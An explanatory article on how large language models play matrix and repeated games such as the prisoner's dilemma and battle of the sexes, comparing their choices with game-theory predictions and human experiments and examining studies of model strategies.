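# How large language models play matrix games and repeated games: cooperation, fairness and the predictions of game theory

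## The games, their predicted outcomes, and how a language model plays them

A matrix game is a simple mathematical model of a choice whose outcome also depends on what others choose. Two or more players each pick an action from a short list at the same time, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions. Economists also call it a normal-form game. Laboratory experiments with such games go back to 1950, and researchers in several fields have since used them to study cooperation, bargaining and conflict. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games. They describe the rules in words, ask the model to choose, and compare its choices with the predictions of game theory and with how people have played.

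Companies have begun to let models buy and negotiate on people's behalf, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, argues that how a model plays these games matters for how such dealings turn out. Social scientists would like to use large groups of models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects, which makes sense only if the models behave as people do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested whether they do. Findings in this field go out of date quickly. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey of the early work, reported that models such as GPT-4 struggled to pick the best action consistently in two-player, two-choice games. A year later Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested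 six newer models on four games in which selfish play hurts everyone. When the games were played once, with no further arrangements, every model always made the selfish choice, as standard game theory predicts.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the vocabulary comes from one game. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
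|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's. The payoffs are labelled by letter: T (temptation) is what you get for defecting on a cooperator, here 5; R (reward) is for mutual cooperation, 3; P (punishment) is for mutual defection, 1; and S (sucker) is for cooperating with a defector, 0. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many papers, including *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), also require 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so the condition holds.

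If the other player cooperates, you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. You get more by defecting in both cases, so defecting is a dominant action, and you can work this out without guessing anything about the other player. The other player faces the same payoffs, so the prediction is that both defect and get 1 each.

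Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player better off, because both payoffs would rise from 1 to 3. Games in which each player gains by defecting, though all would gain if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

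The prediction assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table. Gächter and colleagues specify that their payoffs are material and make no claim about what else people value. Someone who dislikes cheating a partner is, in effect, playing a game with different payoffs. The assumption is even less reliable for a language model, because it cannot spend its points, and whether it treats them as worth having depends on its training and the goals in its prompt.

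### Four more games with two choices

The problem players face depends on the order of the payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game is cooperative in the sense that both players rank the same outcome first.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by deserting. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if you think the chance that your partner will join you is above three in four.

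Chicken is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Driving straight corresponds to defecting, but it is no longer dominant, because against a driver who is sure to go straight, swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0. There are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each, one driver swerves and the other drives straight.

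In the battle of the sexes, also mixed-motive, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both shared evenings are equilibria, and each favours one partner. If the couple play only once, they have no obvious way to choose between the two, but over many rounds alternating is an easy and fair solution.

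Matching pennies is purely competitive. Each player shows one side of a coin; the row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, whatever one player gains the other loses. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is for each player to use a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and show heads half the time. In less symmetrical games the probabilities are different and take some algebra to find.

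Authors group these games differently, which affects summary scores. Affonso's collection of 38 games puts matching pennies in the "coordination" group, with the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, although the column player in matching pennies wins when the two players' choices differ. The collection puts chicken under "risk". It helps to check which games went into a model's coordination score before drawing conclusions from it.

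### Games about dividing and giving

Four other games turn up constantly, and in all of them the players choose amounts or answer offers.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the predicted offer is the smallest possible.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other cannot refuse the split. Game theory predicts that the dictator will keep everything.

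In the trust game, a sender chooses how much of an endowment to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much to send back. A selfish receiver keeps it all, so a sender who expects this sends nothing.

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Each player gains by letting the others pay, so game theory predicts that nobody will pay.

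In Bin Tareaf's version of the public goods game, four players start with 20 points each, and every point contributed to the pot returns 0.4 points to each player. A contributed point therefore yields 1.6 points for the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. Each player finishes with 20 points if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

These predictions demand different amounts of thought. A dictator needs one step: keeping more is better than keeping less. A sender in the trust game has to work out first what a selfish receiver would do. Tewolde and colleagues use a stripped-down trust game in which both players choose at once, and its table makes the extra step visible:

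| | Receiver shares | Receiver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Sender does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The receiver's dominant action is to keep. The sender has no dominant action, because investing yields more than not investing if the receiver shares (10 versus 6) but less if the receiver keeps (0 versus 4). The sender can conclude that investing is a mistake only after ruling out that the receiver will share.

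Their traveler's dilemma requires more steps of the same reasoning. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, both get the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Naming $4 is never worse than naming $5 and sometimes better, so a player can rule out $5. Then $3 beats $4 in the same way, and repeating the argument leads both players to name $2, though they could have received $5 each by both naming $5. A high price alone doesn't show whether a model stopped reasoning early or guessed that the other player would.

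Economists have also built utility functions in which an unequal split itself lowers a player's utility, and under those functions the selfish predictions for dividing money no longer hold.

### Repeating the game

Repetition lets players reward and punish each other, and whether that can support cooperation depends on what they know about the end.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length is announced in advance, both players defect in round ten, just as they would in a single game, because there are no later rounds to influence. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn a later reward and they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) gives the theoretical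 result that permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which every threat would still be worth carrying out when the time came.

The chain of reasoning holds only if each player is sure that the other will reason the same way. Against a player who starts by cooperating and then copies your last move, defecting in all ten rounds earns you 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds then defecting in the tenth earns 32, the most possible. Embrey and colleagues cite a 1982 result by David Kreps and three co-authors, in which a little uncertainty about the other player's type makes several rounds of cooperation an equilibrium. So a model that cooperates early in a ten-round game may be reasoning well. This doesn't explain cooperation in the last round,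 where defecting earns more against any opponent.

Now remove the known ending. After each round a biased coin decides whether another one follows, and the chance that it does is the continuation probability, δ. (Some authors give the stopping probability w instead, with δ = 1 − w.) Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting for ever after. If you keep cooperating, you get R now, R again with probability δ, R once more with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is

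R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If you defect now, you get T once. From then on the other player defects in every round, your best reply is to defect too, and you collect P for as long as the game lasts:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

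With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least one half. At one half, the game lasts two rounds on average. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same condition with rescaled payoffs and points out that grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so if it cannot sustain cooperation, no other strategy can.

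Cooperation is possible when the condition holds, but it is not the only rational course, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any value of δ. S is missing from the formula because the calculation assumes that the other player will cooperate as long as you do. Under a stricter test, risk dominance, grim trigger must still be the better choice when you think the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 for these payoffs. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is worth using even if you think there is only about a 6% chance that the other player is using it too.

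People respond to the first threshold, though loosely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments in which subjects played one repeated game after another with changing partners. In their first game, 34% of subjects opened with cooperation where δ was too low to support it in equilibrium, and 51% did where δ was high enough. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%, so people seem to learn to respond to the threshold by playing.

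Grim trigger is one of four strategies that recur throughout the literature. Each needs to look back only one round, so a small table defines all of them:

| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After you cooperated, other defected | After you defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
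| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it punishes a defection in the next round and forgives one round after the other player returns to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift, sometimes called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

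The strategies behave the same way while everyone cooperates but respond differently to an accidental defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. Two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, get a low payoff, and switch back to cooperation in the round after that. Because win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection, a player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3 a round, as much as mutual cooperation earns.

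Researchers therefore have to look at the rounds after a player defects to tell which strategy a language model follows, because long stretches of mutual cooperation reveal almost nothing about the strategy.

### What people do

People depart from game theory's predictions in all of these games, and researchers usually compare a model's play with the size of that departure. The best figures come from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. For the prisoner's dilemma, *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combines 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. For the ultimatum game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2025), a meta-study that first appeared in 2011, covers over a hundred experiments, and *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Affonso and Bin Tareaf compare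 their models with human averages drawn from this literature.

| Decision | Textbook prediction | Human average | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | 0% | about 37% | Affonso |
| Cooperating in a known last round | 0% | 10–20% | Affonso |
| Contributing to a public good | nothing | 37.7% of the endowment | Affonso |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | smallest possible | 40% of the sum; responders refuse 16% of offers | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
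| Gift in the dictator game | nothing | 28% of the endowment | Bin Tareaf |
| Amount sent in the trust game | nothing | about 50% of the endowment | Affonso |
| Amount returned in the trust game | nothing | about 37% of the tripled sum | Affonso |

In the trust game, the average sender passes on half the endowment, which is tripled, so the receiver gets one and a half endowments. Receivers return 37% of that on average, or about 0.56 of an endowment, so the sender gets back slightly more than they sent.

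The last-round figure is the least certain in the table. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five experiments and found that last-round cooperation ranged from 10% to 37% in people's first repeated game. In their final game it ranged from 0% to 27%, and in most versions it was 12% or less. It is not clear which range is the better comparison for a language model. Like a novice, a model usually starts each game with no record of earlier games, but its training data probably included a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma, which most novices have not read about.

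The one-shot average also pools games with different payoffs. In three experiments with 1,993 participants, Gächter and colleagues found that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much better than mutual defection, although in theory the exact payoffs should make no difference as long as defection is dominant. Mengel had identified a different factor, the loss that a cooperator risks against a defector, but that result disappeared when Gächter and colleagues re-analysed the same data and kept only the games that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates 45% of the time at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is therefore not clearly more cooperative than people, and should be compared with people playing for the same payoffs.

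### Turning a game into a prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a researcher has to turn the table into words. Affonso's prompts have three parts, a layout borrowed from earlier work by Akata and colleagues: the rules, the history of play so far, and a question. A prompt of this type for the prisoner's dilemma might read:

> You are playing a 10-round game with one other player. In every round, each of you picks option Q or option X without seeing the other's pick.
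>
> If you both pick Q, you each get 3 points. If you both pick X, you each get 1 point. If one of you picks Q and the other picks X, the player who picked X gets 5 points and the player who picked Q gets none.
>
> In round 1, you both picked Q. In round 2, you picked Q and the other player picked X.
>
> It is now round 3. Which option do you pick? Reply with a single letter.

A program reads the letter, translates it back into "cooperate" or "defect", looks up the payoffs and adds a line to the history. Then it sends the whole updated prompt to the model for the next round. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the history in the prompt is its only record of earlier rounds. Many studies also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and they store that text for later analysis.

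The words "cooperate" and "defect" are deliberately left out because they have moral connotations and would help a model recognize the game if it had read about it. Affonso draws the labels at random from six pairs of letters and also shuffles the order in which the two options appear. The shuffling matters because order alone can affect a model's choices. When Bin Tareaf swapped only the order of the two actions, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Cosmetic changes of this kind had an effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but nobody can tell beforehand which model they will affect.

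The sample prompt also does not tell the model whether to earn as many points as it can, beat the other player or be fair, so the model's choice reflects whatever its training has led it to assume about a game among strangers. Tewolde and colleagues did give their models selfish goals, which brings the experiment closer to the theory and makes defection less surprising. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do this at scale, so those results cover only one way of asking.

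The opponent can be a fixed strategy, a copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play). Fixed strategies make the cleanest test, because every model faces the same opponent. Experimenters also use them with people. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, human subjects played a robot that they knew was using grim trigger, and the best policy was to cooperate when δ was above 0.5. By contrast, a model given a prompt like the one above is told only that there is another player, and has to infer anything else about that player from the history.

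Cooperation rates depend heavily on this choice of opponent. Over ten rounds, a perfect tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects. A cooperation rate averaged over many opponents therefore depends partly on which opponents were included.

Finally, the researcher runs the same game many times, because a model's answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, and higher values make less likely answers more common. Affonso used 1.0 and Bin Tareaf 0.7. The number of repetitions differs far more. Bin Tareaf ran the basic form of each repeated game 30 times per model. Affonso's smaller models played each pairing five times, and the most advanced ones met each fixed opponent only once in each game. Ten rounds of a single game provide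 weaker evidence than ten separate games, because one early defection can decide all the later rounds. Even with 30 independent one-shot choices, if half are cooperative, the model's true cooperation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

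## The 144 two-choice games of Akata and colleagues

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues designed the three-part prompt that later studies copied. They posted a first version of the study in May 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published an expanded version in 2025, with more models and an experiment on people. They had models play almost every kind of game possible between two players with two choices each. Then they looked closely at one game from a family in which the models scored well and one from a family in which they scored less well.

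Affonso also writes the payoffs in sentences, citing Akata and colleagues as having found that text distorts a model's choices less than a table does. The main text of Akata and colleagues' paper contains no such comparison, so the citation is weaker support for the practice than it appears.

### Sorting and scoring the games

A game with two players and two actions has four possible outcomes. Suppose each player ranks them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with no ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Swapping the rows or the columns only renames the actions, so each game appears in four of these tables, which leaves 144 distinct games. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) gives the same count, and reduces it to 78 by also ignoring which player is which. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and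 0 is the same game as one with 10, 8, 5 and 0. *TMGBench* (2024), a later test of strategic reasoning, uses the same 144 games.

Akata and colleagues sorted the games into six families taken from earlier work. Bruns defined the second-best, biased and unfair families by what the players earn at equilibrium. The table shows how each model scored in each family.

| Family | What the games have in common | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
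|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both players | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The equilibrium is worse for both than some other outcome | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always come out well ahead | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No pair of definite choices is stable | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
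| Biased | Both gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best | Both do well to settle for their second-best payoff | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |
| All games | | 0.697 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.839 | 0.854 |

The researchers tested five models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. Each model played against every model, including a copy of itself, in both player roles. Each game lasted ten rounds, as the prompt stated. The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the models could not reason in writing before they chose. They dropped several smaller open models, which picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

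The published total of 1,224 games does not match this description. Five models playing 144 games in both seats would produce 3,600 games, while three models playing 136 games would produce 1,224. The 2023 preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, covered three models, so the total is probably left over from it.

A model's score is the number of points it earned divided by the number it would have earned if the best outcome for it had occurred in all ten rounds, so the maximum is 1. GPT-4 scored highest in every family of games. All five models did best in win–win games, where the same outcome is best for both players, and next best in the prisoner's dilemma family.

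Comparing one family with another is harder, because the measure takes no account of what the other player would accept. Here is a second-best game from *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| **Down** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |

The row player earns more from Down whatever the column player does, and the column player's best reply to Down is Left. Both then earn 3 out of a possible 4, for a score of 0.75. The example games that Akata and colleagues print also use payoffs from 1 to 4. If they used those payoffs throughout, GPT-4's lowest family score, 0.763, is about what two faultless players would get. But in battle of the sexes, a biased game, players who match earn 4 and 3, so a model playing both roles could average 0.875. GPT-4 averaged 0.798 across the biased family, which suggests that it missed chances to coordinate.

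### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

To study the prisoner's dilemma closely, Akata and colleagues set the payoffs at T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0 and added three scripted partners to the five models. One always cooperated, one always defected, and the third defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine.

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round with the partner that defects once, scored zero, and defected in every later round. The table compares its result with those of two responses that are more forgiving.

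| After the first-round defection | GPT-4's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in all nine remaining rounds (GPT-4's choice) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperate straight away | 72 | 82 | 154 |

Against the same partner, text-davinci-003 took the middle course and earned 74 points. GPT-4 never forgave the partner and earned 16 points more, but the partner earned 64 points less than it had against text-davinci-003.

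The researchers then checked whether their wording had caused this. They changed the order of the options, the letters, and the unit (points, dollars or coins), and they tried cover stories, explicit goals and longer games. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds for every combination of letters and units except two that used coins. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points. But when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the other player's defection. The same hint had made human players more forgiving in an earlier experiment.

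Akata and colleagues conclude that models do well in games that reward self-interest, and that GPT-4 is good at this one because it is "particularly unforgiving and selfish". In *AI Meets Game Theory*, Helmholtz Munich's press release about the study, Schulz went further, saying that GPT-4 sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good".

It is fair to call GPT-4 "unforgiving", but the paper's own figures don't support "selfish". GPT-4 never defected against Llama 2, text-davinci-002, its own copy or the partner that always cooperated. None of them defected against it, and it earned 80 points in each of those games. A selfish player would have earned 100 against the partner that always cooperated by defecting in every round, and Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 each earned 98. GPT-4's play looks much more like grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects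 in every remaining round. The match isn't exact, because GPT-4 could have earned its 43 points against Claude 2 only by cooperating twice while Claude 2 defected.

GPT-4 also does not seem to have been following the equilibrium of a ten-round game, although Akata and colleagues describe its continual defection as equilibrium play. A player that reasons backward from the known last round defects from round 1, but GPT-4 kept cooperating with cooperative partners until the end. The researchers report that it did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when they varied the chance that the game would continue, and they suspect that it could not do backward induction.

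As player 1 against all eight opponents, GPT-4 also earned fewer points in total (581) than Claude 2 (631) or the script that always defects (640). The paper says that GPT-4 played better than the other agents, but it only beat their average score.

The scores for the whole prisoner's dilemma family also suggest that the models did not do well by being selfish. At the equilibrium of any game in this family, both players get less than their best payoff. Payoffs run from 1 to 4, so players who always play the equilibrium score at most 0.75. The five models averaged about 0.82, so they must often have reached the outcome that is better for both players.

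GPT-4's 90 points in the experiment depended on a partner programmed to keep cooperating whatever happened. Its unforgiving policy would earn less against a partner that retaliates. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and defected in the first round by accident. If GPT-4 never forgives, it earns 0 in round 1, 10 in round 2 and 5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, or 50 in total. Forgiving at once would earn it 72.

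### Taking turns in battle of the sexes

In the version of battle of the sexes that Akata and colleagues used, meeting at the football pays player 1 10 points and player 2 7. Meeting at the ballet reverses those payoffs, and going to different places pays nothing. Over ten rounds, the main patterns of play lead to very different totals:

| Pattern | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
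| Always football | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Always ballet | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| Alternate together | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Both randomize, as in the mixed equilibrium | about 41 | about 41 | about 82 |
| Each insists on its own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two players can earn at most 17 points between them in a round, so the maximum over ten rounds is 170. Alternating reaches that maximum and gives both players the same amount. It is also stable, because once the players have settled into taking turns, anyone who breaks the pattern scores 0 in that round instead of 10 or 7. The mixed equilibrium also gives both players the same expected score, but each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, so they choose different options slightly more than half the time. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns.

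Akata and colleagues therefore programmed a partner that alternates, beginning with the option GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds, so their choices matched in only five. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, but each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had followed the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-4 had gained some points by not forgiving a defection.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, cites this result and describes GPT-4 as choosing its own favourite in every round. That is true of its games with the alternating partner, but not in general. Against a partner that always chose ballet, GPT-4 also chose ballet in six rounds out of ten.

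GPT-4 matched the alternating partner in exactly half the rounds every time the researchers changed the letters and the units. Two cover stories, a cooking competition and a collaborative project, did not help either. The researchers also shifted the payoffs step by step until the other option gave GPT-4 the higher payoff. GPT-4 switched to that option but never alternated.

However, when the researchers asked GPT-4 during the game to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. Its predictions were correct from round 3 when they presented the same history as a game between two other players.

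That led the researchers to try a remedy they call social chain-of-thought prompting. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the social version, the researchers first ask the model to predict the other player's choice, then ask it to choose based on that prediction. With this prompting, GPT-4 started alternating in round 5. It made the same choice as its partner in eight rounds instead of five, which works out to 71 points for GPT-4 and 65 for the partner.

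Players can match more often without taking turns. When two copies of GPT-4 both used the method of predicting the partner's move, they matched in all ten rounds, but always on player 1's favourite, so player 1 scored 100 points and player 2 scored 70. A player who expects the other to insist does best by giving in, so predicting the partner's move can lead to a lasting unequal arrangement as easily as a fair one.

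### The experiment with people

For the published version, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of battle of the sexes, in random order. The researchers told them that they might face a person or an artificial agent, but every partner was GPT-4, with the plain prompt for one group and the social chain-of-thought prompt for the other. Participants earned £3 plus up to £2 depending on their points, and after each game they guessed whether they had played a human.

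In battle of the sexes, people who played against the prompted version matched their partner more often and earned more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not clearly change. The main text reports these effects as regression coefficients of 0.33 for coordination (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.51) and 0.24 for mutual cooperation (0.05 to 0.42). These coefficients show the direction of the effects more clearly than their practical size.

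Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human. The reported coefficient is 0.54, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.42, which excludes the estimate. The interval for mutual cooperation is identical, so this looks like a copying error. The reported test statistic (z = 8.31) would still indicate a clear difference between the two groups.

In the Helmholtz Munich press release, Akata says that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". Nobody in the experiment played against another person, so it can't show how often participants would have recognized a human opponent. They had also heard that they might face either a person or an AI, so some wrong guesses were inevitable.

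It is also unclear why the extra prompt worked. The plain version of GPT-4 had to answer immediately, while the prompted version first reasoned about the other player. The prompt may have worked because it added a reasoning step or because that step was about the other player. A third group, facing a model that first reasoned about something else, would have helped to separate these explanations.

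### What later models do

All five models are now obsolete. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a much harder test of strategic play, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action (one that no alternative would have beaten) 99% of the time. GPT-4 had to answer in one token, so the findings about it are not a reliable guide to how a current model plays when it reasons before choosing.

Coordination had already improved by early 2025, at least for some models. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, ran ten-round games of battle of the sexes with the same payoffs of 10 and 7, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fairly well coordinated from the first round and close to perfect by the last. GPT-4o began with mostly mismatched choices and reached moderate coordination. Mistral Large improved but still mismatched more often than not, and Llama 3.1 405B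 remained largely uncoordinated. (The label "GPT-4o" may be wrong, because the authors' list of models gives the version as "gpt-4".)

This test differed from the earlier one. Buscemi and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, then averaged the results over these personalities and five languages; the language also affected play. Their graph shows only whether the two agents chose the same option, so near-perfect coordination could mean that two copies of Claude took turns, or that one of them got its way in every round, as happened with the two prompted copies of GPT-4.

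*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether agents coordinate better when they can exchange a message before each round. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination over ten rounds. With messages, it improved only slightly and stayed below that level. Coordination between copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly over the rounds without messages and declined slightly with them.

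## Inferring a model's strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Akata and colleagues needed a scripted partner that defected once to discover that GPT-4 was unforgiving. Researchers have since tried to recover a model's whole strategy, either by having it play many opponents and matching its moves to known strategies, or by describing each situation to it and asking what it would do.

### Matching moves to known strategies

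In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three now-obsolete models (Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo) play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. This probability ranged from 0 to 1 across opponents, and each model played 100 games against each opponent.

The researchers first checked that the models understood the game, which earlier studies had generally not done. They asked about the rules ("What is the lowest payoff in a round?"), the history ("What did player A do in round 5?") and the running totals. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% for most types of question. Llama 2 did badly when an early version of the prompt left it to add up the points itself, but improved once the totals were included.

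The researchers also had to decide how much of the game's history to include in the prompt. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 settled into defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt included the full history, it soon drifted back toward cooperation, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully. It kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds, so the researchers used a ten-round window in the other experiments.

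In the main games, Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case it almost always cooperated too. Llama 2 switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating once the opponent's cooperation rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and never reached full cooperation. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as people, but the human figures come from experiments in which people played each other and could gain by reciprocating. A random opponent doesn't react, so defecting in every round earns the most whatever the opponent's cooperation rate, and Llama 3 came closest to doing that.

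The best match for Llama 3 was grim trigger, but play against random opponents is a poor way to tell strategies apart. If the opponent cooperates half the time, a grim-trigger player meets its first defection in round two, on average, and from then on plays exactly like a player who always defects. Nearly all of the 100 rounds therefore provide no evidence about which of the two strategies the model is using.

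### Asking about every possible last round

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model directly for its move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. Their prompt described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, using the letters L for cooperation and R for defection. They asked for a single letter with no explanation, and put each of the five questions to each model 50 times.

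The answers give the five probabilities of cooperating that make up a memory-1 strategy. The first is for the opening round. The other four apply when, in the previous round, both players cooperated, only the model did, only the other player did, or neither did. Grim trigger, for example, is (1; 1, 0, 0, 0).

The Forgiver strategy is (1; 1, 0, 1, 1), so it defects only in the round after it cooperated and the other player defected. Generous tit-for-tat plays tit-for-tat but has a small probability of cooperating after the other player defects.

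The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Model | Opening round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
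| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
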